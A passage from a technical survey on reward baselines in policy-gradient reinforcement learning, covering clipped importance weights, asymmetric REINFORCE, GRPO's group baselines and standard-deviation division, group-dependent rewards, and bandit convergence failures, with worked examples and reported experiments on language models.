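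Adding 1 to every reward has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the baseline b, so zero is not a special value for the baseline. The sign of b gives only the direction of the baseline's own contribution. Whether the update as a whole pushes the policy toward or away from the recorded actions depends on the average of r − b over the data, which is positive when b is below the average reward and negative when b is above it.

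### Importance weights and clipping

The standard correction is to multiply each update by the importance weight π(a | s)/μ(a | s). The μ in the average then cancels, so the sum becomes an average under π and the original proof applies again. In the example, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

These weights can become extreme. The weight for a whole answer is the product of the weights for its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If 1,000 tokens each have a weight of 1.01, the answer's weight is about 21,000, and it dominates its batch. Engineers therefore cap or clip the weights, which makes the baseline affect the average update again. The table shows this for the example with zero rewards.

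| Weighting | Weight for continuing | Weight for stopping | Average change, b = 1 | Average change, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Exact | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped at 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Clipped to 0.8–1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.30 | −0.30 |

PPO clips differently, ignoring updates that would move a weight further outside its range but keeping those that would bring it back. In the example, this gives an average change of −0.09 for both baselines, so the leftover term moves the policy towards the data whatever the sign of b. The direction of the bias therefore can't be predicted without knowing the clipping rule.

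Han and Hu restore the cancellation by estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted direction factor, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward. One way to calculate it is to subtract the average weighted factor from each weighted factor before multiplying by the reward. With weights clipped to 0.8–1.2, the weighted factors are +0.12 and −0.72, which average −0.30. Subtracting that average gives +0.42 and −0.42, so any constant baseline cancels. The covariance equals the policy gradient when the weights are exact. When they are clipped, subtracting the average removes the baseline's effect but not the other errors that clipping causes.

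A group baseline does not need centring if each answer has a single weight, but Han and Hu find that it is generally biased without centring if each token has its own clipped weight.

### A baseline as a control on old data

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, omit the importance weights and deliberately use the term that the baseline leaves in the expected update. They argue that a model can learn less from another policy's failures, which it might never have produced itself, than from that policy's successes. With rewards of 0 and 1, the model trains only on successes if the baseline is 0 and only on failures if it is 1.

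Their main theorem covers a policy with one adjustable score per action, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Let V_μ be the average reward in the data. The average update changes the score of action a in proportion to

μ(a)(r(a) − b) − (V_μ − b) π(a)

If b is below V_μ, the second part restrains any action that is already common, and the policy settles where all the surviving actions have the same value τ of this expression. Solving for the probabilities gives

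π*(a) = max(μ(a)(r(a) − b) − τ, 0) / (V_μ − b)

where τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If b equals V_μ, the restraint disappears. Each score then grows at a constant rate, and the action with the largest μ(a)(r(a) − b) takes over completely. Above V_μ, the second part favours whatever is already common, so the result depends on where the policy started.

For example, a dataset might contain three actions. Action A has a reward of 1 and makes up 10% of the data, B has a reward of 0.8 and makes up 50%, and C has a reward of 0 and makes up 40%. The average reward in the data is 0.5.

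| Baseline | Final share of A | Final share of B | Final share of C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15% | 65% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The policy in every row improves on the data. But with a baseline of 1/3 or higher, the policy stops picking A, the best action, because A is too rare in the data to outweigh B. With a baseline of 1, the policy can settle on any of the three actions. If it already picks C 95% of the time, it will end up always picking C, which earns nothing.

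The loss of A matters most when the new policy generates the next round of data. Arnal and colleagues prove that with a fixed baseline below V_μ, no round lowers the expected reward, and that the process reaches the best reward only if the baseline is below some lower threshold, which is 1/3 in the example. A baseline far below the threshold is safe but slows learning. Once C has gone, each round multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.36 at a baseline of 0.25, by 1.25 at 0 and by 1.15 at −0.5.

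One test of the theorem used a problem with 100 actions whose rewards lay between 0 and 1, with an average reward of about 0.54 in the data. After one round of training, results improved as the baseline approached that average, though no policy earned more than about 0.89, while the best action was worth 0.999. Once the baseline reached 0.54, the policy kept only one action. Over 40 rounds, such policies stayed stuck, and baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less, so choosing a baseline from the first round alone would set it too high.

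### Tests on language models

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A copy of the model, which the researchers updated only every 250 training steps, generated eight answers per problem. Each correct answer received a reward of +1 and each wrong answer received −1. The baseline was the average reward of the eight answers plus an adjustable shift.

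With negative shifts, accuracy tended to improve as the shift approached zero. At zero and above, accuracy on both training and test problems collapsed, sooner for larger shifts. Llama 8B collapsed in all seven runs with a shift of 0, while training was more stable in the seven runs with a shift of −0.1. Answers also became less diverse when accuracy collapsed, as the theorem would suggest.

The repeated runs are good evidence of instability in this set-up. They are weaker evidence about the best shift for other models, because 250 steps is a long delay and the theorem treats each prompt as a separate problem. The lower baseline also beat GRPO, a widely used method with a group baseline, on speed and final accuracy, but the researchers wanted further tests before drawing firm conclusions.

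*ASymPO* (2026) suggests why subtracting the average reward may not be enough on old data. The positive and negative weights in a group add up to zero, but the loss multiplies each weight by the answer's negative log-probability under the current model. For example, the negative log-probability might be 0.2 per token for a correct answer and 0.8 for a wrong one that the model has almost stopped producing. Weights of +1 and −1 then contribute 0.2 and −0.8 to the loss, so the wrong answer dominates.

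Lowering the baseline by δ adds −δ ∇KL(μ, π) to the update, which is the same as adding a little supervised training on the old answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives this equivalence for the method and describes the extra term as imitation of an older version of the model. The term imitates wrong answers as well as right ones. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and each has a reward of −1, lowering the baseline from their average of −1 to −1.1 gives each a weight of +0.1, so the update makes all eight more likely.

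Engineers who copy the method from secondary sources need to check the sign of the shift. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the baseline as the average plus δ and gives the recommended δ as 0.01, whereas Arnal and colleagues suggest about −0.1. A positive δ would put the baseline on the side where their runs collapsed.

### Later theory and a rival method

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked when an update on old data at least leaves the best policy alone once training has reached it. Within a broad class of updates, they found two ways. One is to use importance weights for whole answers, with the extreme values that this brings. The other is to penalise the model for departing from a fixed reference policy π_ref and to subtract the average penalised reward. The penalised reward of an answer is

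R − β log(π/π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, this amount is the same for every answer. For example, take two answers worth 1 and 0, β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each half the time. The best policy picks them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, and both penalised rewards are 0.62. Subtracting the average leaves zero for both answers, so the policy stays put whichever policy produced the data.

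A slightly lower baseline then acts as pessimism, the caution about unfamiliar actions that offline algorithms rely on. Cao and colleagues prove that without the shift, the data must cover every policy the program might consider. With the shift, the program can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if coverage is poor elsewhere. This only partly supports Arnal and colleagues, because the proof needs the penalty, which their experiments did not centre on, and a shift that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Quadrupling the number of prompts would halve the shift, whereas a constant shift of −0.1 keeps pulling the model towards old answers.

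*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested a lowered baseline against GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, with mixed results. The average score was 48.4 with the lowered baseline and 46.4 with GRPO. Scores rose on four benchmarks, including from 70.2 to 79.2 on MATH500, but fell on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems, including from 18.5 to 14.2 on the 2025 AIME. These competition sets are small, so the declines may be partly noise, but it is unclear whether the method helps on harder problems.

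Le Roux and colleagues object that a lower baseline achieves stability by partly ignoring failures, which limits how much a model can learn from old data. They give successes a weight of 1 and cap the importance weight of failures at 1. A wrong answer that the model has almost stopped producing then has almost no effect, while one it still produces often keeps its full effect. When they trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, plain REINFORCE got substantially worse as the data aged and PPO stopped improving, but their method kept improving. The baseline still mattered a great deal because it determines which answers count as failures, and the best choice depended on more than the average reward.

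## Group-average baselines in language-model training

A group baseline is the average reward of several answers that a language model gives to the same prompt. The average includes each answer's own reward, so the baseline depends on the answer being evaluated. With ordinary rewards, this only makes the update slightly smaller. Dividing by the spread of the rewards has larger effects, as does using rewards that depend on the other answers in the group.

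### One prompt with eight answers

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a whole answer as one action and uses a group baseline instead of a critic. A critic for a language model is often about as large as the model, so leaving it out saves a lot of computation. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), an older method, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of only the other answers.

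Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and only one answer is right. The group's average reward is 0.125, and subtracting it gives the right answer a weight of 0.875 and each wrong answer −0.125. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven answers, which is 0 for the right answer and 1/7 for each wrong one, so the weights are 1 and −0.143. Standard GRPO subtracts the full group average and then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, here 0.331, so the weights are 2.65 and −0.38.

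| Right answers out of eight | Group average subtracted (right / wrong) | RLOO (right / wrong) | Standard GRPO (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 1 / −0.143 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.571 / −0.571 | 1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.143 / −1 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula behind the last column. When k of the G answers in a group are right, each right answer has a weight of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong answer has a weight of −√(k/(G − k)). Here G is the group size, not the return.

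The two middle columns differ by a constant factor. Let r be an answer's reward, m the average of the whole group and m₋ the average of the other answers. Then

m = r/G + m₋(G − 1)/G

r − m = (r − m₋)(G − 1)/G

In every group, subtracting the average reward of all G answers gives (G − 1)/G times the update from RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other G − 1 answers. RLOO's baseline does not depend on the answer it scores, so its average update is the true gradient, and subtracting the full group average gives (G − 1)/G of that gradient on average. The factor is 7/8 for eight answers and 1/2 for two. A larger step size makes up for it when all groups are the same size, but if sizes vary, a prompt with two answers counts 57% as much as one with eight.

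### Dividing by the standard deviation

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. In a very large group, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the average gives an update of ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. After the division the update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ 2 arcsin(√p)

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes GRPO maximise the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt, instead of the average success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) treats this as one case of a general rule that the way an algorithm turns rewards into weights determines which increasing function of p it maximises.

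The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the weight given to a small gain in the success rate p. It is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. This effect is weaker in practice because real groups are small, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). For a finite group, the weight is the average standard deviation of the group's rewards divided by p(1 − p).

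| Success rate p | Weight in very large groups | Weight in groups of eight | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.86 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.47 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.61 | 92% |

The weight at a success rate of 0.95 is the same as at 0.05, and the weight at 0.99 is the same as at 0.01, so GRPO gives prompts the model almost always solves as much extra weight as prompts it almost never solves. With eight answers per prompt, the weight approaches √7, or about 2.65, as p goes to zero. A prompt with a 1% success rate then counts 1.4 times as much as one with a 50% success rate, compared with five times as much in a very large group.

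This can change what the model learns if the model has to trade one prompt against another. If it can learn to solve every prompt, both objectives have the same maximum. But suppose a change to the model raises one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 50% to 47%. The average success rate falls by one percentage point, yet in very large groups the GRPO objective rises, because the first prompt adds 0.083 and the second subtracts only 0.060. With groups of eight, the figures are about 0.026 and 0.056, so the objective falls.

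*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) derives a weight of √(p(1 − p)) for each prompt. This formula and the earlier one are both correct, although they look like opposites, because this one multiplies a change in the log-odds of success and the earlier one multiplies a change in the success rate. A one-point change in success rate is a much larger change in log-odds at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. For the same change in log-odds, a prompt with a 50% success rate counts 25 times as much as one with a 1% success rate without division by the standard deviation, and five times as much with it.

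That narrowing is an argument for keeping the division. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) analyses a model penalised for moving away from its starting point. With plain rewards, the distance the best policy moves on a prompt is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so very hard prompts hardly change the model. With divided rewards, the leading term of that distance is the same for every prompt the model solves sometimes but not always. Dropping the division suits a designer who wants the highest average score, but progress on rarely solved problems may be a reason to keep it.

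### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes only how much each prompt counts. If the outcome that determines the rewards is partly random, this division can also change which answer to a single prompt is best.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and a model asked for it answers 0.8 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the answer assigned to the actual outcome.

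| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.8 | Reward for 0.9 | Lead of 0.9 over 0.8 | Lead after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 80% | −0.223 | −0.105 | +0.118 | +2 |
| Event does not happen | 20% | −1.609 | −2.303 | −0.693 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.500 | −0.545 | −0.044 | +1.2 |

Before the division, the honest answer of 0.8 gets a higher average reward than 0.9, because 0.9 scores much worse when the event doesn't happen. The same outcome determines every reward in a group, so the division shrinks a large lead and stretches a small one to the same size. After that, only how often each answer scores higher matters, and 0.9 scores higher four times out of five. By the same reasoning, 0.99 beats 0.9.

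*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this effect in two experiments. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. GRPO drove the answers to 1% in every category with a true probability below one half and to 99% in every category above it. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.239 for GRPO, 0.005 for PPO with a critic, and 0.002 for both RLOO and GRPO without the division.

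In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, predicted whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The gap was 0.292 with GRPO and between 0.036 and 0.040 with the other three methods. With all four methods, the model was right 67% or 68% of the time when any prediction above 50% counted as a yes, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

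Removing only the division fixed the predictions, which is strong evidence that the division caused the errors. The experiments cover yes-or-no outcomes and mostly use the logarithmic reward. This mechanism does not arise in mathematics problems with a fixed right answer, because the same answer always earns the same reward.

### Is the group average itself biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones, even without the division. Their analysis covers only mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, since only these produce an update. The average success rate within mixed groups is

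p(1 − pᴳ⁻¹) / (1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ)

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the expected average reward of a mixed group, one with both right and wrong answers, is about 0.176. A right answer should have an advantage of 0.9, but subtracting 0.176 leaves only 0.824. The baseline is too high in every mixed group, because at least one of the eight answers is right, so the average is at least 0.125 rather than the true 0.1.

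The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that the update is biased. The table includes the groups that the analysis leaves out. Its last column gives the average change in the log-odds of a right answer at a step size of 1, for a policy whose only parameter is those log-odds.

| Groups of eight at p = 0.1 | Share of groups | Average baseline | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
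| Mixed | 57% | 0.176 | 0.138 |
| All wrong | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| All groups together | 100% | 0.1 | 0.079 |

Over all groups, the average baseline is exactly 0.1. The true gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the average update is 7/8 of it, as follows from the algebra for a single group. All of that update comes from the mixed groups, and it points in the right direction. Their average baseline is 0.176 because selecting groups by their outcomes raises the share of right answers from 10% to 17.6%. Their average reward rises by the same amount. The revised version of the paper describes the effect as a conditional bias within mixed groups.

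Selecting mixed groups can cause bias, depending on how the program replaces the uniform ones. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He et al., 2026) found that the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training, so engineers have good reason to replace uniform groups. If a program replaces them with mixed groups from other randomly drawn prompts, the average update only becomes larger. But if it keeps sampling new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed, it multiplies that prompt's weight by one over the probability of a mixed group. For groups of eight rewards, that factor is 1.01 at p = 0.5, 1.8 at p = 0.1 and 13 at p = 0.01, a much stronger distortion than dividing by the rewards' standard deviation.

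Yang and colleagues' remedy, HA-DW (History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting), keeps a running estimate C of the model's success rate across recent batches. If a group's average is below C, the method multiplies the weights of right answers by e raised to the size of the gap and divides those of wrong answers by the same factor. If the average is above C, it does the reverse. For example, if C is 0.5 and one answer in eight is right, the gap is 0.375 and the factor is 1.45. The right answer's weight rises from 0.875 to 1.27 and each wrong answer's shrinks from −0.125 to −0.086, before a further constant scales all the weights.

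The researchers added HA-DW to GRPO and two of its variants and trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine comparisons, though scores on a few individual benchmarks fell slightly. With GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, and the score on the hardest problems of one benchmark rose by 3.4 points.

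Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to correcting the bias, but the gains may also come from weighting prompts differently. With right-or-wrong rewards, strengthening right answers and weakening wrong ones both raise a prompt's success rate on average. HA-DW therefore changes how much each prompt counts, but not the direction of its average update. Replacing C with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave averages of 48.1, 47.8 and 48.0, so most of the gain did not require the running estimate.

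### Reinforcing the less bad answer

A wrong answer can receive a reward above its group's average when rewards are graded, but not when every wrong answer earns 0 and every right answer earns 1. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to judge which of two solutions to a programming problem was correct. In one attempt it picked the wrong solution and received a reward of −1, but the group's average was −1.125 because other attempts scored even lower. GRPO therefore gave this failure a weight of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of all answers were failures with positive weights.

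The update is still correct for the reward that the designer wrote down, since an answer worth −1 is better than one worth −2. Garg and colleagues object that such a reward measures degrees of failure unreliably, while the line between success and failure is clear. Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), sets a minimum for the baseline:

b = max(threshold, group average)

With a threshold of 0, the failed judgement has a weight of −1. Once the group average is above the threshold, CoRPO behaves like GRPO without the division.

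CoRPO's baseline depends on the reward it is subtracted from, because that reward can lift the group average above the threshold. But in a group of G answers, raising one reward by 1 raises the baseline by at most 1/G. On average, then, the difference in weight between two answers is between (G − 1)/G and 1 times the difference in their rewards. With eight answers, the baseline shrinks this difference by at most 12.5% and never reverses the answers' order. On fresh data, any large effect of CoRPO must therefore come from the learning path.

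Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge either programming or mathematics solutions and tested it on both. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Training subject | Test subject | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0% | 47.2% |

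CoRPO did worse than GRPO on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that CoRPO learns more general reasoning, but the gains were only 1.5 and 0.2 points, which supports the claim only weakly. CoRPO also learned more slowly on hard problems. Halfway through training, it solved 75.6% of hard programming problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO, though the two were almost level by the end.

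Niu and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which a correct answer gets a negative weight because the rest of its group is better. They limit how negative a correct answer's weight can be and how positive an incorrect answer's weight can be. Both methods give correctness priority over rank within the group, which makes sense only if the designer can reliably tell whether an answer is correct.

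### When the reward depends on the whole group

The algebra for group baselines assumes that an answer does not affect the rewards of the other answers in the group. Designers increasingly use rewards that break this assumption, for example to keep a model from always giving the same answer. Suppose an unusual answer earns a diversity bonus for itself and for the other answers. The others' higher rewards raise the baseline, which reduces the unusual answer's weight.

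Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the consequences. For an answer y, let own(y) be the reward it can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other answers can expect when y is in the group. If the aim is to maximise the average reward of the group, the true gradient is the average of

[own(y) + α ext(y)] ∇ log π(y), with α = 1

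REINFORCE without a group baseline has the same form with α = 0, so it ignores an answer's effect on the others' rewards. RLOO weights an answer by its own reward minus 1/(G − 1) times the total reward of the others, so α = −1/(G − 1). GRPO without the division has the same α, and its update is (G − 1)/G times as large as RLOO's. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is constant and cancels, but when rewards depend on the group, RLOO and GRPO subtract the effect on the others when they should add it.

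A designer might want α = 0, so that each answer is credited only for its own reward, but no sensible aim requires a negative α, which rewards an answer for lowering the others' scores. Gao and colleagues compare this to a zero-sum tournament. They also report that the paper on GAPO, an earlier method, argues that the standard update is unbiased because the reward formula does not contain the model's parameters. That is true of the reward, but the baseline still depends on the answer through the other answers' rewards.

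### Two answers and a diversity bonus

Suppose a program samples two answers, each with a quality q of 0.8, and gives each a reward of q(1 + 2d), where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are identical. The reward for each answer is 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are identical. Either way, both rewards equal the group average, so GRPO gives both answers a weight of zero and the bonus has no effect on training.

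If the qualities differ, the bonus can work against diversity. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are +0.1 and −0.1 if d is 0, but +0.3 and −0.3 if d is 1. GRPO therefore pushes the model away from the weaker answer three times as hard when that answer is different.

Larger groups only partly reduce the bias. For a bonus that depends symmetrically on pairs of answers, GRPO with G answers per group keeps (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of the correct weight. This fraction is zero for two answers, one third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it stays below one half for any group size. If every answer in a group receives the same score for the group as a whole, the baseline cancels that score at any group size.

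Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, gives each answer the weight

R(group) − G/(G − 1) × R(group without the answer)

where R is the total reward of a set of answers, calculated as if they were the whole group. The second term does not depend on the answer, so it reduces variance without adding bias. With ordinary rewards, the formula reduces to RLOO. With two answers, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the program instead subtracts an estimate of the pair's total reward, based on the other answer and the rest of the batch. If that estimate were 3.2 in the first example, the different answers would each have a weight of +1.6 and the identical ones −1.6.

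### Matching the spread of human opinion

A model that answers surveys on behalf of a population should give each answer as often as that population does. One reward for this is twice the answer's share in the population, minus a penalty equal to the fraction of the other sampled answers that are identical to it. With two samples, the penalty is the same for both, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, and GRPO ends up rewarding the most popular answer. Gao and colleagues calculated the distribution of answers each method converges to for a population split 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%.

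| Method | Samples per question | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| REINFORCE without a group baseline | Any | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO | Any | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |

They then tested the prediction on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The researchers trained it on about 32,000 question-country pairs for 200 steps and measured its squared error on 510 new questions.

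The untrained model had an error of 0.20. With two samples per question, GRPO raised the error to 0.49, Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08, and REINFORCE without a group baseline lowered it to 0.13. After GRPO training, on 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples agreed. With eight samples per question, GRPO's error was 0.18 and Team-GRPO's was still 0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help, giving errors of 0.51 with two samples and 0.21 with four.

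An open-ended test gave a similar result. The researchers rewarded quality multiplied by diversity and counted the distinct answers among ten samples. The average was 4.3 for the untrained model, 2.7 for GRPO with two samples per prompt and 4.6 for Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 seven times out of ten. A larger diversity bonus made its answers more alike, as expected from the two-answer example. But the average quality of the first sample was 9.0 for GRPO and 8.5 for Team-GRPO, so the correction may reduce quality in a product that shows only one answer.

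### Limits of the correction

Some designers can keep GRPO and increase the bonus. For a symmetric bonus on pairs, multiplying the bonus by 3 with four answers, or by 7/3 with eight, restores the correct average update, but no multiplier works with two answers. A multiplier also cannot exactly correct a reward that multiplies each answer's own quality by its distance from the others, because that reward treats the two answers in a pair differently. In Gao and colleagues' calculations for such rewards, the best multiplier recovered on average 11% of the optimal result with two answers, 89% with four and 96% with eight. The case for Team-GRPO is therefore strongest when groups are very small.

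Team-GRPO's updates also have a higher variance than RLOO's, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.1 for the calculated group sizes of four or more and about five for groups of three answers. Using more prompts per step reduces this variance but not GRPO's bias. The correction requires no extra model calls when rewards are based on pairs of answers, but if another model has to judge the whole set, it requires one extra judgement per answer.

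The identity holds for any reward that treats the other answers symmetrically, and exact calculations confirmed it. The evidence about training is narrower, coming from one 9-billion-parameter model with few repeated runs and a single update on each batch. Repeated updates with clipping appear only in a small simulation, where GRPO and Team-GRPO still settled close to their predicted policies.

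## How an unbiased baseline can still lead to a worse policy

An unbiased baseline keeps the update correct on average, but this guarantee covers only the next step from the current policy. That step changes how likely the program is to choose each action, and so what it can learn afterwards. After a few unlucky draws, a run may stop trying the best action altogether, even though the average update is correct at every step.

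### Trapped on the wrong arm

Chung and colleagues demonstrated this with a two-armed bandit, a task with one state in which the program repeatedly chooses between two actions, or arms. The right arm always pays 1 and the wrong arm always pays 0. The policy's only parameter, θ, is the log-odds of the right arm, and p is the probability of pulling it. The program learns by natural policy gradient, which in this task divides the ordinary update by p(1 − p). With baseline b and step size α, θ changes by

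α(1 − b)/p after the right arm

αb/(1 − p) after the wrong arm

Weighting these changes by p and 1 − p gives an average of α, whatever the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is −1, the step size is 1 and the policy is equally likely to pull either arm at the start. Each pull of the wrong arm then lowers θ by 1/(1 − p), which is always more than 1. The table shows a run that begins with pulls of the wrong arm.

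| Wrong pull | Chance of this pull | θ afterwards | Chance that all pulls so far are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | −2.00 | 50.0% |
| Second | 88.1% | −3.14 | 44.0% |
| Third | 95.8% | −4.18 | 42.2% |
| Fourth | 98.5% | −5.19 | 41.6% |
| Fifth | 99.4% | −6.20 | 41.3% |

The last column levels off at 41.2%, the chance that the program pulls the wrong arm for ever. The average update stays at +1. After ten wrong pulls, the program has about a 1 in 73,000 chance of pulling the right arm, but doing so would raise θ by about 147,000. That rare jump keeps the average at +1, but it never happens in the runs that pull the wrong arm for ever.

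A run that pulls the right arm first can still fail. That pull raises θ to 4 and p to 98.2%, but a wrong pull at that point lowers θ by about 56, and the program then has practically no chance of recovering. Including these runs, about 42% of all runs end on the wrong arm.

With a baseline of 0.5, the first pull raises θ by 1 whichever arm the program picks, so p rises to 73%. If the program picks the wrong arm on the second pull, p rises to 95%. Every update makes the right arm more likely, as it does with any fixed baseline between 0 and 1.

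Chung and colleagues ran the bandit 100 times for 200 steps with a baseline of −1 at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the wrong arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Smaller step sizes help because a few bad draws change the policy less. In the worked example, halving the step size cuts the chance of never leaving the wrong arm from 41% to 24%. But larger step sizes also made the policy settle faster, so a designer who looked only at learning speed might choose the riskier setting.

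### Baselines with equal variance

At a step size of 1, the variance of the update in this bandit is

(1 − p − b)² / (p(1 − p))

The variance is lowest at b = 1 − p. When p = 1/2, that minimum is at b = 1/2, so baselines of −1 and 2 have the same variance because they are equally far from it. But as with the delivery robot, the lower baseline makes the program repeat its last choice, while the higher one makes it switch.

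Chung and colleagues proved that this difference affects the final policy. If the baseline stays more than 1 below the minimum-variance one, the policy can converge to the wrong arm. If it stays within 1 on either side, the policy converges to the right arm. If it is 1 or more above, they could prove only that θ eventually passes any given level, not that it stays there. With a baseline 2 above the minimum-variance one, for example, θ keeps falling back because, once the right arm is almost certain to be chosen, each pull of it lowers θ by about 1 and makes that arm less likely.

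The minimum-variance baseline is safe with two arms but not always with three. In one counterexample, three arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chooses each with equal probability. The baseline starts at about 0.57, which is below the second-best arm's reward, so pulling that arm makes it more likely. As the arm becomes more likely, the baseline falls towards 0.5 because it gives most weight to the arms that the policy rarely pulls. The table compares this baseline with the value function, which is the policy's average reward.

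| Probabilities of the arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0 | Minimum-variance baseline | 0.7 minus that baseline | Value function | 0.7 minus the value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.567 | 0.133 | 0.567 | 0.133 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.512 | 0.188 | 0.660 | 0.040 |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.501 | 0.199 | 0.696 | 0.004 |

With the minimum-variance baseline, the program keeps strongly reinforcing the second-best arm even when it already pulls that arm 98% of the time. It therefore has a positive chance of never pulling the best arm again. A fixed baseline between the two highest rewards, 0.7 and 1, has a higher variance but guarantees convergence to the best arm, because only that arm becomes more likely to be chosen after it is pulled. This is mainly of theoretical use, since choosing such a baseline requires knowing those two rewards.

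The risk of ending on a worse arm depends heavily on the policy's starting probabilities. In simulations where the policy started with a 0.6% chance of choosing the best arm, some runs with the minimum-variance baseline ended on the second-best arm, as did some with a baseline 0.5 lower. All 40 runs with a baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance one ended on the best arm. So did all the runs that used the value function as the baseline, though they took longer. When all arms started with equal probability, the minimum-variance baseline worked very well and only the lower baseline failed.

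### Four rooms

To test whether the effect also occurs in tasks with many steps, Chung and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one corner room. The two adjacent rooms contain goals with rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contains a goal with a reward of 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards are worth about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.87 from the start. They calculated exact action values for every update, so errors in value estimates could not explain the results.

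With natural policy gradient, lower baselines made the policy lose entropy faster. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and it is zero when the policy always makes the same choice. With a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the average return over 50 runs was zero because the agent got stuck on behaviour that reached no goal in time. Higher baselines preserved more entropy and led to higher returns, but the policies did not fully converge to the best route.

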